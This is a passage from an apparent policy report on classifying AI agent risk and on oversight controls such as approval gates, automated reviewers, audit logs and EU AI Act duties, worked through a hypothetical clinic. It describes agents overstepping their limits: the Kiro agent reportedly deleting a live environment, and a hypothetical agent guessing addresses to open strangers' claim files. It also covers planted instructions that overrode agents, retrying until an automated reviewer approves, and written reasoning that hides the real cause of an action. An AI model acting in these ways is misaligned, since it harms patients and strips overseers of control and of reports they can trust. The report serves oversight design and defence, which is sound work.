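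Finer classes of action are even harder to assign. A co-author of one reversibility scheme disagreed with about half of its labels, as the last section described. The advantage of impact in the CSET experiment is therefore better evidence for a few broad severity levels than for a long list of action classes.

Even when assessors agree on an autonomy score, the score may measure more than independence. Cihon and colleagues describe their taxonomy as covering two attributes of autonomy, "impact and oversight". An agent can therefore score higher because its actions reach further, even if a person approves every one of them. If such a score predicted harm, it would be hard to know whether the agent's independence or its reach was responsible.

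### Schemes that combine both

Since autonomy and the task both affect expected harm, several schemes use both. They differ mainly in whether they keep the two apart.

IMDA lists autonomy, the complexity of the whole system and reliance on an outside supplier under likelihood, and use, reversibility and access to sensitive data under severity. Access to external systems is on both lists. An agent that sends data to another company may leak it, which makes the harm more severe, and one that reads untrusted web pages is easier to attack, which makes harm more likely.

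This division matches the harm formula fairly well, but IMDA doesn't weight the factors or give a rule for turning them into a class, so two hospitals could agree on every factor and still choose different controls. IMDA does suggest taint tracing as a way to examine what might happen outside the assigned task. An assessor maps every route by which untrusted data could move through the system. At the clinic, this might show that text in a patient's message can reach the step that writes prescriptions.

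Wójcik, Rulkiewicz and Domienik-Karłowicz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Readiness in Clinical Trial Operations*, place autonomy and impact on separate axes. They argue that autonomy alone is not enough, because two tools with the same autonomy can have very different effects. One might summarise administrative documents for staff, while the other might explain a consent form to a patient who is deciding whether to join a trial. The strictest checks apply to high-impact uses and to anything close to autonomous action on eligibility, safety or regulatory documents.

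An approval gate can miss a whole type of error. Suppose an AI tool searches patient records for people who qualify for a trial, and a coordinator checks each name it proposes. The coordinator may catch a patient who does not qualify, but will never see the name of a qualifying patient the tool overlooked. The check catches none of these missed patients, even though a human approves every enrolment. An assessor who saw only "human approval required" would underestimate the tool's risk.

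Wójcik and colleagues also rate the evidence behind each use, which gives some indication of how well its error rate is known. On their scale of 0 to 8, no use scored above 6, and most of the evidence came from past records or technical tests instead of live trials. They describe their framework as unvalidated.

The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* assigns each agent to one of three tiers. An assessor scores the agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, such as autonomy, reversibility, data sensitivity and the number of people an error could affect. A single 3 puts the agent in Tier 3, the highest, and so does the top level on Feng and colleagues' autonomy scale. These rules are meant to prevent an average from hiding one serious risk. For example, an advisory system that handles regulated data averages only 1.42 but still goes in Tier 3.

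The framework also averages the scores, but under its stated rules the average has almost no effect on an agent's tier. An average of 1.5 or more requires at least one score of 2 or 3, and that score already puts the agent above Tier 1. Apart from the separate rules for autonomy levels, an agent's tier is its highest score.

That makes the tiers cautious but coarse. The clinic's agent would be in Tier 3 because it handles patient data, and it would stay there even if the clinic removed its prescribing and deletion tools or put a gate on every action. Splitting it into a scheduling agent and a medication agent would not lower the tier either, because a system of several agents takes the tier of its riskiest member. IMDA's advice on OpenClaw recommends this kind of split to avoid one "all-powerful" agent. A clinic that followed the advice would reduce its risk but stay in the same tier.

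The worked examples also show how much the scoring depends on the assessor. A payment agent and an assistant that answers common questions both end up in Tier 2. The payment agent gets the lowest score for authority to act, although the framework's rubric gives a 3 to an agent with full authority to execute transactions. A score of 3 would put it in Tier 3. The framework's developers acknowledge that scoring is subjective. Of the seven types of agent in the examples, four are in Tier 3, three in Tier 2 and none in Tier 1.

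### What a combined score hides

Even an accurate combined score loses information the clinic needs, because a frequent nuisance and a rare catastrophe can get the same score. If an agent sent prescriptions without approval and got only one in 180,000 wrong, each prescription would have the same expected cost as an appointment change, ten cents, but the clinic would need an emergency plan only for the prescriptions.

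The score also doesn't show which control would help. A gate catches errors, a backup undoes harm, and taking away a tool prevents the action altogether. If the clinic knows only that an agent scored 7 out of 10, it can't tell which of these to choose.

Multiplying grades is less reliable than multiplying measured quantities, because grades only show order. If an organisation multiplies an autonomy level from 1 to 5 by a severity level from 1 to 4, an unsupervised program that summarises web pages scores 5 × 1 = 5. An agent that prescribes drugs with approval at every step scores 1 × 4 = 4, so the web page program looks riskier. The calculation treats level 4 severity as four times as bad as level 1, but the real ratio might be 400.

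Using two grades avoids most of this. "High severity, approval required" is about as short as a single number, and it shows the reader both how serious a failure could be and what safeguard is in place.

### The Kiro outage

A 13-hour outage in December 2025 involved Amazon's coding agent Kiro. The Financial Times first reported it the following February. According to Reuters' summary of that report, engineers at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, allowed Kiro to make certain changes, and the agent decided to "delete and recreate the environment".

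Amazon disputed the report and blamed user error, specifically a role with the wrong access settings. It said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The outage affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud costs, in one of 39 regions, and Amazon said no customer had contacted it about the interruption. According to The Decoder, Amazon also said the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and AI's involvement was a coincidence.

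The two accounts differ on blame but are reasonably compatible. Kiro's permissions allowed the deletion, and Kiro, according to the newspaper, chose to carry it out. A person with the same permissions could have done the same, but whether one would have depends on error rates, which a single incident can't establish. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools.

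Classifying Kiro by autonomy level might have missed the danger. An Amazon spokesperson pointed out in PYMNTS's *AWS Denies Report That Service Outage Was Caused by AI Coding Tool* that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before any action. An assessor who graded it by that default would have given it a low level. Grading it as the engineers ran it would have given a higher level, but would not have shown that it could delete a live environment.

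Classifying by use would probably have done no better. Coding is not a high-risk use under the EU's rules, and repairing a tool that displays costs sounds like minor work. That classification would have been based on what the engineers wanted Kiro to do, but the damage came from an action they had presumably not asked for.

Classifying by action works better here. Deleting a live environment belongs in a strict class whatever the job, so software that enforced the class would have stopped the call and asked someone, unless the engineer's broad permissions also let the agent skip the check. Amazon introduced mandatory reviews afterwards, according to *Amazon Says Access-Control Failures, Not AI Autonomy, Behind AWS AI-Linked Outages* on the news aggregator Particle.news. If so, the company blamed the permissions but also added a human check.

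How combined schemes would have rated the agent depends on what the assessor knew about its permissions. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* puts coding agents with access to live systems in its highest tier and simple code completion in the middle one. IMDA's factors would also have captured broad write access. But the agent's permissions were broader than expected, so an assessor who relied on the expected ones would have underrated the agent's risk under either scheme. To avoid this, an organisation would have to take the permissions from the live system at each assessment, not from the form filled in at approval.

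According to Amazon, the incident did little harm. Putting deletion in a strict risk class would have overstated the incident's severity, though the same call could have done far more damage with access to a more important system.

### Reading files outside the assigned task

Action classes worked well for Kiro because deletion is obviously dangerous, but they work less well when an agent oversteps its task by reading. In a hypothetical case, the clinic asks its agent to look up rebate rules on a public health insurer's website. The agent notices that the address of each published form ends in a number, tries other numbers, and opens strangers' claim files.

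Nothing in the record changes, but no one can undo the disclosure, so r is zero. If the agent needs approval only for consequential writes, g is zero too. The clinic could not have seen this risk from the agent's autonomy level, which is the same for reading the rebate rules and reading the files. Almost any scheme that classifies agents by use would also put this one in its lowest class, because its use is looking up public information.

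The action class fails as well, because each request is an ordinary visit to a web page and the address of a claim file looks just like the address of a form. Sorting reads by the sensitivity of the data requires knowing what is in a file before the agent opens it. The clinic could apply such a rule to its own charts, but not to files on another organisation's server.

Schemes that grade the whole agent by what its tools can reach do better here. IMDA counts access to external systems as a risk regardless of the agent's current job. In the *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, an agent that can reach third-party systems scores 3 for reach and goes in the highest tier. However, every agent with an open web connection gets the same treatment. The highest tier's controls, which include outside validation and continuous monitoring, might also detect the first claim file only after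 the agent had opened it.

The clinic could use action classes to decide which of the agent's known actions need approval, and a grade for the whole agent to decide which tools and connections it gets. The grade would be based on the agent's actual permissions and the worst it could do with them. For the rebate search, the clinic might limit the agent to a list of approved web pages, so that the software would refuse the first address the agent guessed, before the agent saw a file.

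## Human approval before consequential actions

A list of approved web pages works for the rebate search because the clinic never needs its agent to open strangers' claim files. The clinic does need the agent to send prescriptions, so it can't block them, and the usual control is an approval gate. A gate prevents harm only if the software holds the action until a reviewer approves it and the reviewer notices when the action is wrong. Software can reliably hold the action, but the evidence on whether reviewers notice errors is less encouraging.

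### One prescription, from request to decision

Suppose a patient asks the clinic to renew a blood pressure drug. The agent reads the chart and produces a tool call that specifies the patient, drug, dose, quantity and pharmacy. The agent framework checks the call against the clinic's rules, which require approval for prescriptions, and queues it instead of passing it to the server. The agent is told that the request is pending and can carry on with other work.

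A physician then opens the request. IMDA advises organisations to keep such requests short and clear, and to show the risk of the action or a confidence score instead of long logs. But if the agent writes the summary and has misread the dose in the chart, the summary will present the wrong dose as the patient's usual one. The clinic could have ordinary software fetch the last signed prescription and the latest kidney results, and show them next to the proposal.

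The wording of an approval request matters too. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese technology company Tencent, explains complex commands in plain language before a user approves them. In IMDA's example, the agent proposes to back up a database and describes this as "a read-only operation". The command does leave the original database unchanged, but it also copies everything in it. If a clinic employee approved the same command, it would create a new file of patient data that somebody has to protect.

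The physician has three options:

- Approve: the framework sends exactly the call that the physician saw, once. If the agent later changes the dose or the pharmacy, it needs a new approval.
- Edit: the physician corrects the quantity, for example, and the framework repeats its automatic checks on the new version.
- Reject: the framework discards the call and returns the reason to the agent, which may propose something else.

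IMDA thinks a choice between approving and rejecting is enough for straightforward actions, while editing suits complex ones, such as multi-step plans. For high-risk actions, an organisation can also require a written justification for approving or rejecting.

IMDA recommends denying an action by default when human supervisors are unreachable or when no approval policy covers what the agent is attempting. This is the right default for deletions, but a patient may run out of tablets if a prescription renewal waits in a queue over a long weekend. A clinic would need to deny the action and also pass the request to another physician after a set time.

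### What triggers a request

IMDA names four triggers for approval. The clinic examples in the last column are hypothetical.

| Trigger | IMDA's examples | At the clinic |
|---|---|---|
| High-stakes actions | Editing sensitive data, final decisions in health care or law | Changing a medication list |
| Irreversible actions | Permanent deletion, payments, sending communications | Deleting a duplicate chart |
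| Atypical behaviour | Opening a database outside the agent's work, or choosing a delivery route twice the usual length | Opening 40 charts to move one appointment |
| Limits set by the user | Purchases above a certain amount | A physician who wants to see every change for her transplant patients |

The clinic can write down the first two triggers in advance because they depend on the class of action. The trigger for atypical behaviour depends on what the agent normally does, so it works only once the clinic has enough history to know what is normal. It might then catch a string of unexplained reads that no list of dangerous actions would include.

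Approvals also need a time limit. In Tencent's CodeBuddy, permission to edit files lasts for one session, while permission to run a shell command can be permanent for that command or project. A permanent approval saves time, but it also covers later situations that the user never considered. Tencent partly addresses this by requiring new approval when a command resembles an approved one but looks suspicious, for instance because it has a second command attached.

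### Why a permission is stronger than an instruction

The clinic could create a gate by writing "always ask a physician before sending a prescription" in the agent's instructions. The model would probably comply most of the time, but other text in its input, including a patient's message, could override the instruction. In the test described earlier, agents followed planted instructions in nearly half of runs.

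Permissions don't depend on the model's choice. The clinic can give the agent an account that may draft prescriptions but not send them, and let only separate approval software send them. If the agent tries to send a prescription itself, the server rejects the request. IMDA prefers such system-level rules for higher-risk actions, and notes that instructions in prompts also tend to vary between users. It still considers model-based safeguards useful where a fixed rule is hard to write, such as for detecting harmful content.

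One of IMDA's cases applies this to payroll. At Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data privacy company, the human resources director issues a digital credential before each monthly run. It specifies which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the most the agent may transfer in total. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks anything outside it. The director therefore approves a whole batch in advance, within limits, instead of each payment. Such limits do not catch every mistake, because the total would be the same if the agent swapped two employees' salaries.

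The clinic would also have to stop the agent from emailing the pharmacy instead.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of high-risk systems, such as the benefits office's deciding agent. The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use, with measures that match its risks, autonomy and context. The people assigned to oversee it must be able to:

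- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept what an automated system proposes without checking it enough
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene or stop it

Under Article 26, the deployer must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. These rules contain no general requirement that a human approve each action. The closest requirement applies to remote biometric identification, where two people must usually verify a match before anyone acts on it. A benefits office could therefore satisfy Article 14 without human approval of every decision, if its staff could monitor the agent and override it effectively.

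Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is narrower but already in force. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone unemployment benefit clearly qualifies, while moving a routine appointment probably does not. Such decisions are allowed if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. In the contract and consent cases, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the decision. Decisions based on health data face further restrictions.

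Human approval can take a decision outside Article 22, but only if the human involvement is meaningful. Guidelines that Europe's data protection authorities revised in 2018 require the reviewer to have the authority and competence to change the decision and to consider all the relevant data. In 2023 an Amsterdam appeal court applied this idea to Uber, which had deactivated drivers' accounts after software flagged them for fraud. Uber said employees had reviewed the cases, but the court found that Uber had not shown that their role was much more than symbolic.

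The EU's Court of Justice went further that year in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A benefits office may therefore still be making automated decisions if an official signs each refusal but nearly always follows the agent's recommendation. This depends on how the office reaches its decisions in practice, so the evidence on reviewers is legally relevant too.

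### Do reviewers catch errors?

The closest evidence on the clinic's approval gate comes from a simulation published in 2025, in which Joshua Biro and colleagues asked 20 primary care physicians to answer 18 patient messages with the help of AI drafts. Four of the drafts contained planted errors. On average, the physicians missed about two-thirds of the errors, and only one physician dealt with all four. For each faulty draft, 35% to 45% of the physicians sent it unchanged.

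Wrong advice can also mislead people who have had training. In a 2025 randomised trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 physicians with 20 hours of training in AI six written cases and optional advice from a language model. One group got correct advice throughout, while the other got deliberate errors in three cases. The first group scored an average of 85% for diagnostic reasoning and the second 73%. After adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. The trial compared good advice with bad, so it doesn't show whether the physicians would have done better with no advice. But it suggests that being aware of automation bias, as Article 14 calls for, is not enough to prevent the bias.

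An older experiment did include a condition without advice. In 2017, David Lyell and colleagues had 120 medical students prescribe drugs in a simulated electronic system. In the simplest scenarios, correct automatic alerts reduced the share of students who missed a prescribing error by 38 percentage points. When the system failed to give a needed alert, the share was 33 points higher than among students who had no alerts. The students seem to have taken the lack of an alert to mean that the prescription was safe. A clinic that adds a confidence score to its approval requests might see the same effect when the score is wrongly high.

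Evidence from public administration is more mixed. In three Dutch experiments, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023) found no sign that people followed an algorithm's advice more readily than the same advice from a human expert. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied child welfare workers in an American county where a technical fault sometimes made the software show the wrong risk score. The workers were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong, even though overriding it could require a supervisor's approval. They had information about each family beyond the score, which an approver who sees only a summary would lack.

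None of these studies tested people who approve an agent's tool calls. The medical ones were simulations in which errors were common, appearing in more than a fifth of Biro's drafts and half of the cases in Qazi's second group. Real errors may be rarer, and rare errors are easier to miss. In a 2005 experiment modelled on airport baggage screening, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues found that people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. If the same holds for approvals, reviewers will miss a larger share of an agent's errors when the agent is more accurate.

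### Checks on the reviewers

IMDA suggests that organisations monitor how often each reviewer rejects or changes a proposed action and how quickly they respond. A low override rate may indicate rubber-stamping, and very short response times may indicate automation bias or fatigue. Organisations can also look for reviewers whose decisions differ sharply from their colleagues'.

The override rate is hard to interpret by itself. If 2% of the clinic agent's prescriptions are wrong, a perfect reviewer would override only two in 100. A reviewer who approved everything would override none, but so might a perfect reviewer in a week when the agent made no mistakes. Airport security checks screeners more directly, using software that inserts images of fake weapons into the X-ray stream and records whether the screener notices them. The clinic could add test requests with known errors to the queue,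 as long as the software could never send them to a pharmacy. With 50 test requests, the clinic could tell a physician who catches 70% of errors from one who catches 30%.

IMDA also recommends choosing reviewers who know the field and teaching them how agents typically fail, such as by relying on outdated policies. It warns that a model's written reasoning may not accurately explain its action. A reviewer who approves a prescription because the explanation sounds sensible may be relying on reasoning that did not produce it.

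### Fewer requests, checked more carefully

Reviewers have limited time, so a clinic has to choose between checking every request quickly and checking a few carefully. Suppose the agent makes 200 requests in a day, 20 of them consequential, and gets 2% wrong. On average, that gives 0.4 consequential errors and 3.6 minor ones. A physician with 100 minutes for reviews can spend 30 seconds on each of the 200 requests or five minutes on each of the 20 consequential ones. Suppose she catches 30% of errors in a quick check and 70% in a careful one. The 30% is close to the rate for Biro's physicians, but the 70% is a guess.

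| | Gate all 200 requests | Gate only the 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Consequential errors that pass | 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 | 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 |
| Minor errors that pass | 3.6 × 0.7 = 2.52 | 3.6 |

Requiring approval only for consequential requests lets through fewer than half as many consequential errors, but leaves all 3.6 minor errors unreviewed. It prevents 0.16 more consequential errors and lets through 1.08 more minor ones, so it is better if a consequential error is more than 6.75 times as bad as a minor one. Prescriptions and appointments easily meet that condition.

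The result depends on the detection rates. If the physician could catch 70% of errors across all 200 requests, requiring approval for every request would let through the same 0.12 consequential errors but only 1.08 minor ones, so it would be the better policy. There is some evidence that large numbers of prompts tire people. In a 2006 review, Heleen van der Sijs and colleagues found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts, although many of those alerts were irrelevant and clinicians were right to override them.

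The clinic also has to identify the 20 consequential requests correctly. If it mistakes five of them for minor ones and lets them through without review, the expected number of consequential errors rises from 0.12 to 0.19, which is still below the 0.28 expected when it checks everything. The clinic would have to misclassify more than half of the consequential requests before checking everything became safer.

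### The case for mandatory approval

Defenders of mandatory approval can point out that the rule is simple to audit and makes a named person responsible for each action. An organisation that reviews every action also learns how often its agent is wrong. And a reviewer can prevent the harm from an irreversible action only by stopping it beforehand.

Anthropic, by contrast, argues that requiring people to approve every action adds friction without necessarily adding safety, and that it matters more whether they can monitor the agent and intervene. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reported Anthropic's figures on its coding agent, Claude Code. New users let the agent work without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users with around 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more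 often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users.

Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy, in which people stop approving each step and intervene when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but there are other explanations. Anthropic notes that Claude Code requires manual approval by default, so some of the rise may come from people adjusting the settings to their taste. Experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks that need more correction. Neither figure measures how many errors people caught. Anthropic also sells agents, so it has a commercial interest in lighter approval rules.

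The argument also applies poorly to prescriptions, because a physician who notices a wrong one in the log may not reach the pharmacy in time, whereas a programmer who interrupts an agent can usually restore the earlier version of a file. But Anthropic objects to requiring approval for every action, not for a few dangerous ones, so its position is compatible with requiring approval for the 20 consequential requests.

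Approval also creates work for the people who give it. Mache, Klimaschewski and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work*, interviewed 25 physicians and nurses in Germany, who expected agents to reduce routine paperwork but create new work in monitoring, checking and handling exceptions, while responsibility stayed with the staff. These were expectations, not measurements. If they are right, a clinic that saves ten hours of clerical work may need some of that time for reviews, and should plan for this before counting the hours saved.

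### Automated reviewers

Some companies use a second AI system to decide which actions need human approval. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe one at Cursor, which makes a coding tool. Fixed rules and sandboxes handle most commands. For the rest, a small model examines each action before it runs and can open files to see, for example, what a script would do. It checks whether the action fits the user's request and considers the possible consequences. If it blocks the action, it sends an explanation to the main agent, which can look for a safer method without interrupting the user.

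The reviewer blocks about 4% of the actions it examines, and about 7% of chats in this mode include at least one interruption. Some of Cursor's business customers had previously seen roughly 40% of actions blocked, a figure that can't be compared directly with the share of chats interrupted. Cursor tested the reviewer on 6,122 labelled examples from its own developers' work, along with invented cases such as agents reading secrets or touching live data. The figures show that the reviewer rarely interrupts people, but they don't show whether it is safe, because Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it let through.

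Cursor describes inconsistent decisions, where the reviewer might allow the same case six times and block it four times, and used repeated runs to find and fix such cases. If any remained, an agent that kept trying would usually get approval. With a 60% chance of approval on each attempt, the chance of at least one approval in three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. An organisation should therefore limit repeat attempts, or send the action to a human after the first block.

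An automated reviewer can weaken or strengthen a gate, depending on where it is placed. Suppose it flags 90% of the wrong prescriptions at the clinic, and a physician sees only the prescriptions it flags. If she catches 70% of the wrong ones she sees, the combined detection rate is 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, compared with 70% if she saw all 20 consequential requests. If the clinic instead sends her all 20 and uses the automated reviewer to pick out suspicious cases among the other 180, it can only add to what she would have caught, provided the extra cases don't take too much of her time.

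### Utah's plan to withdraw approval in stages

Utah's trial with Doctronic initially requires human approval for every prescription renewal and removes that requirement as evidence accumulates. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy set out three phases in its agreement with the company.

| Phase | Patients | Physician review | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 250 | Every renewal, before it goes to the pharmacy | Share of requests the system approves, agreement with physicians, technical success |
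| 2 | Next 1,000 | Every renewal, after it has gone | The same, plus how often patients and pharmacists ask for a physician |
| 3 | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | The same, plus patient satisfaction and speed |

Some safeguards apply in all phases. The system must pass complex or contradictory cases to a physician, and patients and pharmacists can ask for a physician at any time. Pharmacists can see that a renewal came from an AI system. Doctronic must send the state a monthly report, and either side can end the trial at any time for any reason.

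Before the trial's second phase can start, the system must demonstrate consistent safety as well as reach 250 patients, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The department wrote the response in April, after 11 of the 14 members of the state's Medical Licensing Board signed a letter calling for the trial's suspension. The department refused to suspend it because a licensed physician was still reviewing every renewal.

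About three months into the trial, the state had received no reports of serious safety incidents. The trial appears to have stayed in its first phase since then. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* said it was still in phase one after the state had published five months of results. In October, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report, also said a physician had to approve each renewal before it reached the pharmacy.

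The agreement names benchmarks but sets no pass marks, while a later Utah trial with a company called Legion sets both. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, physicians must agree with Legion's system in more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000. Doctronic's physicians agreed with 91% of its recommended renewals, which would fall below both of Legion's thresholds if the two trials measure agreement the same way.

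The 91% figure suggests that the physicians are not simply approving everything. If the five-month rates held in the second phase, with one request per patient, the system would recommend renewal for about 720 of the 1,000 patients. About 65 of those renewals, which the gate currently holds back, would go to the pharmacy before a physician could ask for more information. Most would probably do no harm, but the patient might already be taking the tablets by the time the physician objected.

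There are two reasons to be cautious about the results so far. First, Doctronic's own physicians carried out the reviews, although Fierce Healthcare reported that the state has begun an independent one. Second, according to TechTarget, the physicians judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug and the system failed to ask about it, the reviewer might not know about it. In May, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) considered whether the trial should require access to the patient's existing health record.

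The first phase is too small to rule out rare dangerous renewals. Even if physicians found none among 250 patients, the true rate could be as high as about 1.2%, using the standard rule for 95% confidence (three divided by the number of cases). Sampling in the third phase would also be slow to detect rare errors. If the system handled 1,000 renewals a month and one was dangerous, a sample of 5% to 10% would have a 5% to 10% chance of including it. If one such error occurred every month for a year, reviewers would have a 46% to 72% chance of seeing at least one.

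The phases depend on the number of patients, regardless of which drug they take. Doctronic's permitted drugs include vitamin D, the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban, and the painkillers ibuprofen and naproxen. These blood thinners and painkillers are the same kinds of drugs that caused the bleeding risk in the clinic's example. A scheme based on severity would require human approval for blood thinners long after it had stopped requiring it for vitamins.

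The system that enters the third phase may also differ from the one physicians checked in the first, because the agreement provides for regular updates to its clinical guidelines and for training it on patient outcomes. In a commentary cited by TechTarget, Michelle Mello of Stanford warns that vendors may be able to change such tools significantly without the scrutiny the first version received. To address this, Utah could require physician approval again for a fixed number of patients after each major update.

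## Logging actions and stopping an agent

If Utah's trial reaches its third phase, physicians will review 5% to 10% of renewals after the prescriptions have gone out. They will need a log to find out what the system did, and a way to stop it if the sample turns up a dangerous renewal. A log helps people find a bad action and work out its cause, and a stop function keeps the agent from repeating it, but neither control prevents the first bad action.

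### One entry in the log

Suppose one of the clinic's patients is due for surgery, and the surgeon's letter asks her to pause apixaban, a blood thinner, for two days. A nurse tells the clinic's agent to update the chart from the letter. The agent proposes to mark apixaban as stopped, and a physician approves the change. A complete log entry, with invented names and numbers, might look like this.

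| Field | Entry | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 14 May, 10:16:32 | When did the record change? |
| Agent | Clinic agent 2, with its model and instruction versions | Which agent acted, and in which configuration? |
| Acting for | Nurse Lind | Who asked for the work? |
| Authority | Permission to edit this patient's medication list until 11:00 | What allowed the agent to make the change? |
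| Information | Surgeon's letter of 12 May, medication list version 12 | What had the agent read? |
| Exact call | Update medication list, patient 4417, apixaban, status "stopped" | What did the agent request? |
| Before | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, active | What would somebody have to restore? |
| After | Apixaban 5 mg twice daily, stopped | What will later checks find? |
| Approval | Dr Haddad, after 9 seconds, with the summary she saw | Who approved it, and on what basis? |
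| Result | The server holds version 13, and a second read shows the new status | Did the change take effect? |
| Task | Task 8812, step 6 | What else did the agent do in the same job? |

Two weeks later, a pharmacist asks why apixaban is no longer active on the patient's list. She follows the log entry to the surgeon's letter, which says "pause", so she can tell that the agent made the mistake, not the surgeon. She can also see that the physician approved a one-line summary in nine seconds. The clinic can use the version numbers to find other letters that the same configuration handled and check them for the same mistake.

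A log has to take the result of each action from the record itself. In the MedAgentBench runs described earlier, agents received confirmations for orders that the server did not hold. A log built from those confirmations would have shown 189 successful requests.

Health care has standard formats for such entries. HL7's *Resource AuditEvent*, a draft for the sixth release of the FHIR standard for health data, has fields for who took part, who initiated the event, the policy that authorised it, the patient and the outcome. It has no dedicated fields for the old and new values, but the entry should point to the exact version of the record, so a reader can find the old list if the server keeps old versions. HL7 also expects the application and the server to log the same event separately, because a missing or conflicting entry can reveal a problem. For example, if the clinic's agent framework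 logged 40 changes to medication lists and the server logged 43, someone would need to explain the three extra entries in the server's log.

The established audit standard for health records is ISO 27789, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). *Health informatics — Audit trails for electronic health records* (2021) covers systems that make a protected log entry whenever someone opens, adds to, changes or archives a patient's health data. At a minimum, each audit record gives the user, the patient, the action, and the date and time. A draft of the next edition, *Health informatics* (2026), keeps that minimum, and its full format also has fields for the purpose of use and the outcome. But the draft leaves support for reconstructing data to other standards, so a clinic could meet the minimum and still not know what a medication list contained before the agent changed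 it.

### Why logs fail

The simplest failure is a shared login. If the clinic's agent uses Nurse Lind's account, the log attributes every change to her, and the clinic can't block the agent without locking her out too. IMDA recommends giving each agent its own identity, which it can prove cryptographically, and tying that identity to a responsible person, department or supervising agent. The log should also record whether the agent was acting independently, as it may at night, or for a particular nurse, as it may during the day. A central register of these identities helps the organisation find agents it no longer needs and remove their access.

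Sub-agents make authority harder to trace. Suppose the nurse's request goes to a coordinating agent, which starts a second agent to read the letter and a third to edit the list. If the log records only the agent that edited the list, the pharmacist can't see that the request began with the nurse or that a different agent misread the letter. IMDA notes that current login systems are typically designed for one individual, so they don't work well with agents that create other agents or serve several users with different permissions. For now, the clinic can give each sub-agent its own identity and log every handover, including the task and permissions passed on.

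IMDA also suggests, as a rule of thumb, that users should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves. For example, a receptionist who isn't allowed to edit medication lists couldn't get the agent to edit them, even though the same agent is allowed to do so for a physician.

A log is weak evidence if the agent can change it. An agent with broad access to the clinic's files might delete old entries while clearing disk space, without anyone intending to hide anything. IMDA advises organisations to ensure that nobody can delete the records of an agent's failures. The framework or the record server should write the entries to an append-only store, which accepts new entries but no edits or deletions. The agent's account should have no access to that store.

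A hash chain can reveal tampering. A hash function turns any text into a short code, and changing a single character produces a different code. Each entry's code covers both the entry and the code before it:

code of entry *n* = hash(entry *n* + code of entry *n* − 1)

If somebody alters entry 500, the codes stop matching from that point. A person who controls the whole store could recalculate the later codes, so the clinic would also need to send the latest code to an outside system, perhaps every hour. The chain can reveal that an entry was changed later, but not whether it was accurate when it was written.

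In *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, Dinc and Ardic (2026) want audit trails to document an agent's reasoning for later review. These entries can give a reviewer a lead, but they may not describe the real cause of an action. In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this by adding hints to exam-style questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Newer models may differ. The clinic can test a suspected cause more directly by running the agent several times on a copy of the chart, with and without the sentence about pausing apixaban. If the agent marks the drug as stopped either way, the sentence was probably not the cause.

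A detailed log can also become a second, less protected copy of the patient's chart. To avoid this, ISO keeps only identifiers and links to the chart in the audit trail. HL7 treats access to audit entries as highly privileged and would mask some of the content even when patients ask about the use of their own data. Links work well for the medication list if the chart system keeps old versions, but a link to a duplicate chart leads nowhere once the agent deletes that chart. For deletions, the clinic would need to keep an encrypted copy of the chart under tighter access rules than the log's.

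### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

Three articles of the AI Act deal with the logs of high-risk systems:

- Article 12 governs design. Under the text in the European Commission's *Article 12*, a high-risk system must allow the automatic recording of events over its lifetime. The log has to help people identify risks and substantial modifications, monitor the system after sale, and supervise its operation.
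- Article 19, which artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces, applies to providers. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months.
- Article 26 sets the same minimum for deployers. According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, they must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think that it presents a risk even when they follow the instructions, they must inform the provider or distributor and the authorities, and suspend its use.

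Other EU or national law can change the six-month minimum for keeping logs, and banks keep these logs with the documents that financial services law already requires. The logging rules start on the same dates as the Act's other high-risk duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

Article 12 describes the purpose of logs in more detail than their contents. It lists minimum fields, such as the start and end of each use and the people who verified a match, only for remote biometric identification. The provider of the benefits office's deciding agent therefore has to work out which events to log. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-Keeping* suggests an inference log, which records each time the model produces an output, along with details of the circumstances. An engineer can use it to find inputs that cause unwanted behaviour and to detect drift, a gradual change in the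 data or the system's performance.

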